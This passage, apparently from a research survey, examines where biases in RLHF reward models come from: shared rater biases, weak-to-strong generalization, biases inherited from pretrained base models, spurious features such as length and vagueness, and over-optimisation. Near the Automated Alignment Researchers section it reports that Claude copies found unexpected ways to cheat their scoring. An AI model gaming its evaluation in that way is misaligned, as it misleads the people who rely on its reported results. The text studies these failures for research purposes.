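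Collecting more data doesn't remove a bias that raters share. With 100 choices from the first panel, the estimated difference would typically be about 0.2 away from 1 by chance. With 10,000 choices, it would be only about 0.02 away, so the developer would become more confident of the wrong number. Checking how well the model fits the data wouldn't reveal the bias either. If every rater has b = 1, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a reward that includes a bonus for length.

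Biases that cancel across raters still make the reward less accurate. Suppose half the raters have b = 3, half have b = −3, and one answer is better by 1. If the two answers are the same length, the reward recovers the full difference. If they differ by one unit of length, in either direction, it recovers only about 0.20, because raters choose mostly by length. The reward favours neither long nor short answers, but it is much worse at separating good answers from bad ones when their lengths differ.

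A developer therefore can't remove a leaning by recruiting more people who share it, but can remove it by recruiting people who lean the other way. This works for a taste that divides the population, but not for the taste for flattery and long-windedness found in the follow-up to PRISM, because few people lean the other way. An ideology in the critical theorists' sense would be just as hard to average out, because even the people it harms may hold it.

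### The jury theorem

Averaging has a good reputation partly because of the jury theorem, another result from Condorcet's 1785 essay. If each member of a jury is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. For example, if each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 jurors and 98 per cent with 101.

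The theorem also implies that if each juror is wrong more often than right, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right. If each juror is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 jurors is right about 2 per cent of the time.

Raters' errors are not independent if the same feature misleads them all. Suppose each rater is right 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of comparisons, but only 20 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse answer is longer. A single rater is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority of 101 raters is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time. Adding raters improves overall accuracy, but on the comparisons where length is misleading, accuracy falls from 20 per cent to almost zero.

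This affects rewards directly when developers train on the majority's choice instead of on every vote. In the first panel above, where everyone has b = 1, 73 per cent of individual choices go to the longer answer, but 88 per cent of majority votes among five raters do. Training on majority votes therefore raises the difference in reward from 1 to about 1.95, even though the raters' bias is the same.

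Replacing people with several AI judges may not make errors more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how much two language models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A panel of leading models may therefore give far fewer independent judgments than it has members.

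### Can a capable model correct its teacher?

So far, the reward model has simply fitted whatever choices it received. But developers start it from a base model that may already know a lot about the subject, so it could in principle learn what raters were trying to do without copying their mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this at OpenAI, with a small language model as the teacher. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

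(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (copy's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the copy 80 per cent and the student 62 per cent, the student has recovered 10 per cent of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only imitates its teacher recovers none of that gap.

Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the widest gap between teacher and student.

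The results were much worse for reward models. Students trained on a small model's labels for the comparisons used to train ChatGPT usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF as then practised would probably scale poorly to models whose work people can't evaluate.

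In the reward experiment, the labels treated as correct were human raters' choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would have corrected the small teacher model's mistakes and learned to predict the raters perfectly, including any bias they shared. The experiment therefore tests whether training can remove errors that the teacher adds to human judgments, not the harder question of whether it can remove errors in the judgments themselves.

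### Why shared errors are the hard case

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students on sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. A student with enough data did far better than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly better when the errors followed a rule it could easily represent. For example, putting the errors on the longest questions made students copy them sooner.

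In an extreme version, the team added a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels by repeating the verdict. It recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 per cent on the original tasks.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites work proving that a student model can surpass its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes, and other work linking the size of the gain to how badly it fits them. A bias that most raters share and apply consistently is easier to fit than one rater's lapse of attention. Training therefore tends to correct the errors that averaging the raters' judgments would remove, and to keep the rest.

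Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this. Their students had never specialised in predicting the mistakes of small language models, whereas a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned to predict what people will say, so it may imitate human errors much more easily.

### Later tests

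Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether a reward model that beats its teacher on one set of human comparisons also does so on another. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a 1.7-billion-parameter one, using Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The larger model was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on new comparisons from the same dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on a different harmlessness dataset.

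Adding a penalty for moving too far from the base model's internal representations often improved transfer, and was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained this way did better than its teacher on the dataset it was trained on and 2.61 points worse than its teacher on another. Le and colleagues suspect that students pick up the peculiarities of one dataset. That is plausible, but the datasets also had different raters and judging rules, so a reward that correctly learned one group's preferences could still look wrong by another's.

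Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a student model trained on the labels of a teacher that has learned a misleading association, for example that cows stand in pastures. Such a teacher tends to get the minority of cows in deserts wrong. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that if these minority cases are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels, the student always improves on the teacher, given enough examples. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish no matter how many examples there are. They found the same pattern in experiments on image benchmarks.

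By analogy, a judge that has seen few prompts in a dialect may pass its mistakes on to the reward when a developer asks it to label many such prompts. The reward's training data would then cover the dialect better, but the reward might still be poor for that dialect.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws out a model's existing knowledge without using human labels. One test was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The five people hired for the study were right 60 per cent of the time, while the method reached 80 per cent, as high as training on the correct answers. Training on human judgments would have limited the model's accuracy on this task.

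The same paper includes a test designed to fail, in which the team pretended to like only poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A method that relies on a model's existing concept of quality can avoid repeating raters' mistakes, but it will also miss any preference that isn't already part of that concept, since it can't distinguish a prejudice from an unusual taste. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that every method it tested did worse when the data contained a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth, and that the methods were often overconfident on questions about values. Earlier tests used tidier data, so their results may have been too optimistic.

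In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment on a chat dataset, with small Qwen models as teacher and student. Two Anthropic researchers spent a week improving four known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked largely by themselves for five more days and recovered 97 per cent. But Anthropic also reported that the copies had found unexpected ways to cheat the scoring, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. A very small model's mistakes may also have little in common with a prejudice that a whole panel of raters shares.

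### Taking a known bias out of the data

If neither averaging nor a capable learner will remove a shared bias, a developer who knows about it could correct the data. For instance, she could give more weight to comparisons in which raters chose the shorter answer, until length no longer predicted their choices.

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) examines models trained to compare two sentences. In one dataset, the model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Among training examples containing "nobody", 2,368 were contradictions and only 13 were not, so a model could do well on those examples by reacting to that one word. The researchers reweighted the examples to weaken thousands of such associations at once, then trained new models.

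The models' bias fell somewhat, but strong evidence of it remained, even in models with no earlier training on other text. Serrano and colleagues found that balancing single words had strengthened the associations between two-word phrases and particular labels, so the models could still learn a similar shortcut from the phrases.

These were classification tasks, so the figures may not carry over to rewards. But preference data contain many similarly correlated features. Long answers tend to have more headings, caveats and polite openings, so a reward model could still favour length through these features after a developer had balanced the data for length. Testing the finished reward on pairs of answers that differ only in length would reveal this, but checking the balance of the data would not.

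## Which biases come from the pretrained model instead of the feedback?

A reward model usually starts from an existing language model, so it may favour some answers before it has been trained on any comparisons. Correcting the preference data can't remove a bias that came from the base model. To test for such a bias, a researcher can keep the feedback the same, change the base model, and see whether the reward changes. This is much easier than replacing raters, because researchers can download several base models and train them on one dataset.

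### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used exhaustive token search in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Several of them had introduced the method in 2025. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The researcher pairs a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with every token in turn and records the reward model's score for each. The search covers every one-token answer, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a language model happens to produce.

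In the 2025 study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data.

To test whether this result reflected a broader pattern, the team used a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two kinds of concern in writing. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to individual goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", relate to ties with other people. The team scored nouns from the dictionary with ten public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, using 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

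When ranking words as answers to what the best thing is, the Llama-based models placed agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If two bell curves are 0.4 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher one is greater than a random draw from the lower one about 61 per cent of the time.

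When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. It would not have reversed if the reward models simply scored certain words highly whatever the question, for example because those words are common. The team also tested words from five moral categories. For three of them (authority, loyalty and sanctity), the difference between the families was the same whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so it is hard to call those differences values.

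Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

The 54 prompts also have limited variety because they are all rewordings of two questions. The public models differed in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

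### The same feedback on different base models

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one for words like "families", then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

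They also varied the source and amount of preference data. The source made little difference, but the amount mattered.

| Comparisons used in training | Base models | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 77,000 | Llama and Gemma | Remains |
| About 100,000 | Llama and Gemma | Mitigated |
| About 100,000 | Llama and Qwen | Remains |
| More than 630,000, with a regulariser | Llama and Gemma | Remains |

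Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Another team trained the pair in the last row with a regulariser, a term in the training objective that preserved each model's ability to generate text. The regulariser may also have preserved the base models' values, so this pair doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to change those values in ordinary training.

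A large developer can easily collect 100,000 comparisons, but smaller projects often have fewer. Christian and colleagues also warn that correcting many values at once may take more data than correcting this one.

The controlled runs used small models and trained only a small set of added parameters, leaving the original ones fixed. Retraining the whole model might have weakened the base model's influence further. The team apparently trained one model per condition, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary by chance. The results are mainly for one-word answers, which few people want, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The paper also says that the bias affects the behaviour of language models trained on these rewards, but the team didn't train any.

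Even so, this is a cleaner test of inheritance than any of the studies of human raters. The rewards differed even though the feedback was the same, so the difference must have come from the base models.

### Did the base models already contain feedback?

Biases inherited from the base models didn't necessarily come from pretraining. The Llama and Gemma versions in these experiments were instruction-tuned, so Meta and Google had already trained them on example answers and feedback. The bias toward freedom or love could have come from the companies' raters or guidelines.

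Christian and colleagues checked this by testing the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text, alongside the instruction-tuned ones. They calculated the probability each model assigned to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the 54 prompts. The same pattern appeared in both versions. Judging by the published test statistics, it accounted for about 22 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in the instruction-tuned versions and 17 per cent in the pretrained ones.

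They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Apart from scale and a constant for each prompt, it is the same log ratio as the implied reward in direct preference optimisation:

log(p_Llama(y) / p_Gemma(y))

where p(y) is the probability that a model gives answer y. Used directly, this formula gives extreme scores to junk. If one model gives a meaningless token once in a million answers and the other once in a billion, the logarithm is 6.9. For a word that one model gives 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, it is only 0.69. The team therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the junk token's score to almost nothing and the real word's to 0.31.

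On this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama and three Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The 21 results aren't independent, since they come from ten models. The difference is consistent across the models in both families, but because all ten were instruction-tuned, the results don't show whether it came from pretraining or later tuning.

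The evidence that the leaning comes from pretraining is therefore the test on 82 nouns in two small models. It shows that the leaning existed before Meta and Google tuned these models, so tuning isn't needed to explain it. But tuning may have strengthened it, and the study includes no reward model trained from a model that had only been pretrained. Web text used in pretraining may also include chatbots' answers, in which case earlier feedback could have influenced even the pretrained versions.

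Other research gives mixed support to the claim that pretraining matters more than tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data.

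Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that tuning strongly affected models' political stances. They started from purely pretrained Llama and Qwen models and asked them 550 questions on contested topics at many points during training. Training a small Llama model on the WildChat dataset raised the share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca instead hardly changed that share but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

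WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral replies. OpenAI's training of GPT-3.5 probably influenced the model trained on those answers. A value that seems to belong to an instruction-tuned base model may therefore have come from another company's feedback.

### Feedback changes what it bears on

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the tuned models on a standard preference dataset, and report that this did little to change their stances. This slightly understates the effect, since two of the three training methods raised support for action on climate change by 20 and 27 points, but most of the shifts were smaller. The team's explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, which resembles what Zhang and colleagues found with candidate answers. With artificial data in which the answers clearly disagreed, preference training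 could change the models' stances.

The mathematics of a simple linear reward shows why. Let w be the weight the reward gives to some feature, such as an emphasis on freedom. Each comparison changes w in proportion to

(1 − σ(Δr)) × Δf

where Δr is how far the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected one's, and Δf is how much more of the feature it has. If two answers about mortgages emphasise freedom equally, Δf is zero and the comparison leaves w where it was. A million such comparisons would leave it there too.

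The first factor shrinks as the reward gets better at predicting choices, which might also explain why the gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing. The formula suggests that a base model's biases will last longest where the comparisons have little to do with them, although large reward models aren't linear, and training on one feature can shift others.

This helps make sense of a study that seems to contradict Christian and colleagues. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether social biases pass from pretraining into classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments. Before this training, they altered the model's biases by adding random noise, removing gender associations from its representations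 of words, or skipping pretraining altogether.

None of this made much difference to the finished classifiers. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she", however much gender association the team removed. Even without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation for toxic comments was weaker, at 0.64. Biases in the training data for each task explained far more of the variation than biases in the pretrained model.

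The team removed every comment that mentioned a group, such as gay people, from the toxicity data. This helped a classifier with no pretraining but hardly helped a pretrained one, which still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic.

The more than 400,000 biographies showed directly which pronouns go with which jobs, so they outweighed anything RoBERTa had learned before. Once the comments contained nothing about gay people, the classifier relied on what it had learned in pretraining. Preference data probably resemble the second case on the question of freedom and love. A developer who deletes sensitive topics from the preference data may therefore leave the base model's prejudice in place. Adding comparisons between answers that differ on the topic would be more likely to change it, as long as the raters don't share the prejudice.

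*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had more success correcting a model in advance. Its method first trains the model on one task with a penalty for bias, then on another task without the penalty, and some of the reduction in bias carries over. So how a developer intervenes before the final training may also matter.

Feedback and the base model also have competing influences on the policy. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models choose what to say to someone whose cake, for example, deserved one star. They inferred from the choices how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and making the right impression. They trained all eight combinations of two models (a Qwen and a Llama), two feedback datasets and two training methods.

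The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. After that, Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama did, whichever feedback it had received. The feedback had a smaller effect, in the expected direction. For instance, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than a dataset designed to encourage truthfulness and instruction-following did.

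This is limited evidence about rewards, because a policy keeps some of its base model's tendencies even if the reward is neutral. The comparison also understates the influence of feedback, since every run with a separate reward model used the same one, ArmoRM, whichever dataset supplied the examples. In those runs, the four models' scores converged on one measure, how informative a speaker wants to appear. With direct preference optimisation, Qwen and Llama still differed on it. The shared reward may therefore have overridden the base models' influence on that measure.

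### Political leanings from plain facts

Raters' politics should have little effect on a reward learned from feedback about facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that included everyday facts and school science. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a model that had been pretrained but not trained on feedback. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

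In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The team had already removed the small amount of political content it found in the datasets. To check whether true and left-leaning statements merely shared a style, it also trained a very simple model that recognised only short sequences of words. This model showed a similar leaning on one dataset but no clear match on the other three.

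Fulay and colleagues leave the origin open, though they suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining how politicised some topics are. Pretraining is the obvious candidate when the feedback contains almost no politics. But they tested only one family of base models, so they couldn't tell whether a different family would have changed the left-leaning bias. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Some disputes, such as those about climate change, are also partly about facts, so a reward model that had learned to recognise truth might favour one side because its statements are more accurate. On taxation, however, the reward models favoured the right-leaning statements.

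This left leaning is puzzling because Santurkar and colleagues found that pretrained models tend to give more right-leaning answers than tuned ones. One possible explanation is that training on facts draws on what a model associates with truth, which can differ from the opinions it gives by default. Researchers could test this by swapping the labels so that false statements score higher. The leaning should reverse if it depends on an association with truth, but stay the same if it enters the reward from the base model regardless of the labels.

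### Is pretraining text just another social source?

Critics of RLHF can reply that people also wrote the pretraining text and that developers decided what to leave out. Steed and colleagues offer some support for this. They suggest that the same cultural patterns appear throughout both pretraining text and later training data, and that RoBERTa treats "gay" as toxic because people often use the word as an insult online. They also note that almost all their data came from internet users who had not been paid and had not given explicit consent. On this view, the bias still has a social source, but that source is the writers and whoever selected their work rather than the raters.

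The reply is correct. A bias doesn't become natural or neutral because it came from a billion web pages instead of forty contractors. But the reply would apply to almost any bias, since people wrote all the text.

The difference between Llama and Gemma suggests that rewards do not simply reproduce the dominant values of the society behind the pretraining text. Both models come from American companies that drew this text largely from the web, so if rewards did reproduce those values, identical feedback should have given the two models much the same values. Instead, Llama leans towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love", which makes American capitalism a weak explanation for Llama's preference. A difference between Chinese and American culture is also a weak explanation for Qwen's stronger leaning towards communion, because Gemma leans the same way. Cultural explanations would have fit the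 opposite results for Llama and Gemma just as easily.

Comparing two base models reveals only their differences, so it would miss any leaning that both had absorbed from the web. All 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and Elle found that reward models with different training ranked social groups similarly. A common source in society would explain both findings, but so would similar tuning methods.

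Critics could also argue that Meta and Google filtered the web differently, but they would have to say in advance which kind of filtering produces which leaning. Outsiders can't compare the filtering because neither company has published its training text. The models also differ in size, design and vocabulary, so the text may not be the cause of their different leanings.

A preference for freedom or love does not obviously help one group dominate another, but it may be linked to gender. Christian and colleagues cite research showing that recommendation letters describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. A researcher could test whether a reward model scores "ambitious" lower in a reference for a woman than in the same reference for a man, and whether the difference depends on the base model.

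Researchers could test the explanation that Steed and colleagues give for the word "gay" by training two language models from scratch on the same text, except that one version would leave out posts using the word as an insult. They would then build a reward model from each, using identical comparisons that never mention gay people. If the explanation is right, the reward model built on the filtered text should score answers about gay people higher than the other does. Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining a model on different texts costly and unrealistic, which is true of large models. But the smallest model that Fulay and colleagues used had only 160 million parameters, and a university laboratory could probably afford to train two of that size.

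## Can a reward model hold biases that none of the people behind it held?

Even with different raters and different pretraining text, a reward model could still be biased, because some biases arise during fitting. Raters choose between whole answers, and the reward model must infer which features led to each choice. If it infers wrongly, it may reward something no rater cared about.

Suppose raters care only about information and always choose the more informative answer. In 80 per cent of the pairs they see, that answer is a bulleted list and the other is prose, and in the remaining 20 per cent the formats are reversed. If the reward model can recognise a list but can't yet judge information, it fits their choices best by giving lists a bonus of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. It will then always score a list above equally informative prose, although the raters would have split evenly. Hiring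 new raters who also care only about information would not change the bonus, but showing them more pairs in which the prose is more informative would reduce it.

### Five features, tested one at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases in five features common in chatbots' writing: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. They compared these two versions, so any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The team scored both answers in each pair with four public reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons, and counted the higher-scoring answer as the model's choice.

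The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but this understates the contrast, since the correlations have opposite signs.

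The averages don't show how much the results differed between features. People and reward models both chose the more structured answer about 90 per cent of the time, so the reward reflected a real preference. People chose the longer answer 34 per cent of the time and the reward models 60 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 21 and 48 per cent. The reward models also chose vague answers far more often than people did, but they did not choose flattering answers more often. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

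Some of the disagreement comes from the human raters. A two-to-one vote counts as 67 per cent agreement in the paper, and agreement on length averaged only 72 per cent, which implies that the three raters were unanimous on about one pair in six. Three other raters might well have judged many of the remaining pairs differently. Agreement was higher for vagueness, but those raters were three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about.

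### Did the training data contain these biases?

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 of the comparisons used in training. When only one of two answers was structured, it won 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4 per cent of the time.

A reward model can turn such a tendency into a preference that holds every time. A 65.5 per cent win rate corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 for structure, and if two answers differ only in structure, even a tiny bonus always gives the same one the higher score. Part of the apparent exaggeration therefore comes from how the study counts choices. A reward model that correctly predicted a 54.4 per cent preference for jargon in every pair would count as choosing jargon 100 per cent of the time.

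This mechanism fits some of the five features better than others. For structure, the training labels, the fresh raters and the reward models all show the same preference, as we would expect if the reward inherited it from humans. The preference for jargon may also be inherited, because the training labels slightly favoured jargon, even though the fresh raters disliked it.

Length and vagueness are better candidates for a bias that nobody held. Both correlated about as much with the training labels as with the fresh raters' choices, so the labels don't obviously explain why the reward models favored them more than the raters did. The models may have been responding to something else in the rewritten answers. In the paper's example, the vague answer has headings and the more specific one is continuous prose, so a model that rewards structure could appear to reward vagueness.

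The people who labelled the training data may have held these biases themselves. The fresh raters, mostly people in the United States and Britain recruited through Prolific, had not labelled that data, so the difference between them and the reward models might be a difference between two groups of people.

Much of the training data may not have human labels. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes the collection, people labelled the 7,221 comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset. But the collection has about 80,000 comparisons, and some come from four "fully synthetic" datasets that language models generated. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also favoured vague answers much more than people did. If similar judges labelled the training data, the reward models could have inherited this bias from them. Having people relabel the same pairs and then retraining the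 reward models would show whether the bias goes away.

### Words that score too high or too low

Reward models can also rank single words and names differently from people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 items with a ranking from EloEverything, a website whose visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with one another's. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among visitors and 6,591st on average among the models.

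Christian and colleagues suggest that this last result is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, the reward model may learn to penalise the names as well as the insults. Its bias would then run opposite to the raters' attitudes, because the more consistently they rejected insults, the more the model would penalise any mention of those groups.

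They didn't test this explanation by changing the training data, and the comparison is rough. The site's visitors were self-selected, saw pictures, and compared two items at a time, while the reward models scored each item as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The name of any group of people is an odd answer to that question. But one model scored "homosexuals" among the very lowest of roughly 128,000 tokens, below a lot of meaningless computer code, which the oddness of the question doesn't easily explain.

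The same study found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the pattern when the question asks for the best thing. After the team adjusted for emotional tone, the effect remained significant in only two of the ten models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the base models, which give common words high probabilities. Raters may also have contributed, since people tend to like what is familiar, but few would call an answer better because its words are common.

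### Disagreeing with the training labels

A reward model may contradict the choices it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons plus other data, and one trained only on the other data. The first model agreed with 74 per cent of Anthropic's comparisons, and the second with 57 per cent. The first therefore contradicted 26 per cent of the comparisons despite having trained on them, including 8 per cent that the second got right.

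Contradicting raters' choices doesn't necessarily mean the model had a bias of its own. If raters split 60–40 on a pair, even a perfectly fitted reward must contradict four in ten of their choices. Revel and colleagues found that many pairs were nearly indistinguishable, and an AI labeller had no preference in 73 per cent of them.

When the AI labeller had a preference, it agreed with the raters on 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models got right. On the pairs that both got wrong, it agreed with the raters only 34 per cent of the time and otherwise agreed with the reward models. All three systems might have learned the same standard of helpfulness in pretraining, one that differs from the raters'. Or the raters might have made mistakes, in which case the reward models' preferences were correct. We can't determine which explanation is right from the agreement rates alone.

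A test with reworded answers gives clearer evidence that the reward model is sensitive to style. The team had a language model reword 1 per cent of the data without changing its meaning, and the reward model's agreement with raters fell by 3 percentage points. Of the features examined, only changes in how positive the text sounded significantly predicted new disagreements. The effect was small, increasing the odds of a disagreement by about an eighth.

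### Learning who wrote the answer

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what a reward model picks up from the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. They trained a small Llama-based reward model 25 times on different samples of participants, leaving each person out of five of the runs. They measured how much better the model predicted a choice when that choice had been in its training data. A large improvement suggests that the model memorised the choice instead of learning a general rule that covers it.

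In PRISM, one of the strongest influences was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward model had no label for the author but could recognise the style. On new comparisons, it tended to favour styles that participants had generally liked, and it did much worse when someone preferred an answer from an unpopular model. It also seemed to learn a general rule favouring long answers and answers that did what the user asked, and to memorise the cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

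Participants probably wanted good answers, whoever wrote them. If one language model usually gives better answers, its phrasing becomes a sign of quality, and the reward model may reward that phrasing even in a bad answer. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that they found associations, not causes. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Newer reward models, different mistakes

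Some of these biases appeared in older or smaller systems, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) found similar faults in leading public reward models. They tested four recent models and an older one from OpenAssistant, mostly on questions with known answers, so they could identify mistakes without relying on raters' opinions.

On school mathematics problems, the older model was more likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one if the correct answer was long-winded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. They presumably never wanted correct answers to lose marks for length, so the bias came from their choices but didn't reflect their values.

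All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. Fein and colleagues then took questions that each model could answer correctly by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Their scores also varied slightly with which language model's style an answer resembled. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular styles.

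### How optimisation turns a tilt into near-certainty

Strong optimisation can make a policy more biased than any of the raters. When the panel with mixed tastes in length split 59–41 in favour of the longer of two equally good answers, that answer's reward was 0.37 higher. If the base model gives both answers equally often and β is 10, the policy's odds of giving the longer one are exp(3.7), or about 40 to 1. Even the raters on that panel who like long answers choose the longer one only 73 per cent of the time.

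Optimisation can also make a rare answer common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a base model produces two reasonable answers 49 per cent of the time each and a worse one 2 per cent of the time. The worse answer gets the highest reward because of an irrelevant feature. If we assume that its reward is 0.5 higher than that of each other answer, the policy gives it about 3 per cent of the time at β = 1 but 75 per cent at β = 10, where a higher β means stronger optimisation. The reward might have looked accurate on a sample of the base model's answers, since the answer with the badly wrong reward hardly ever appeared.

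Researchers call it over-optimisation when further gains in the learned reward make the answers worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the gap between the learned reward and that standard grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. The same pattern appears in methods without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that most later work has taken the reward model as given, without examining how much optimisation a particular amount of preference data can support.

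*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that in experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained on larger reward models did somewhat better by the intended standard. Policy size made little difference, but the experiments included only two sizes.

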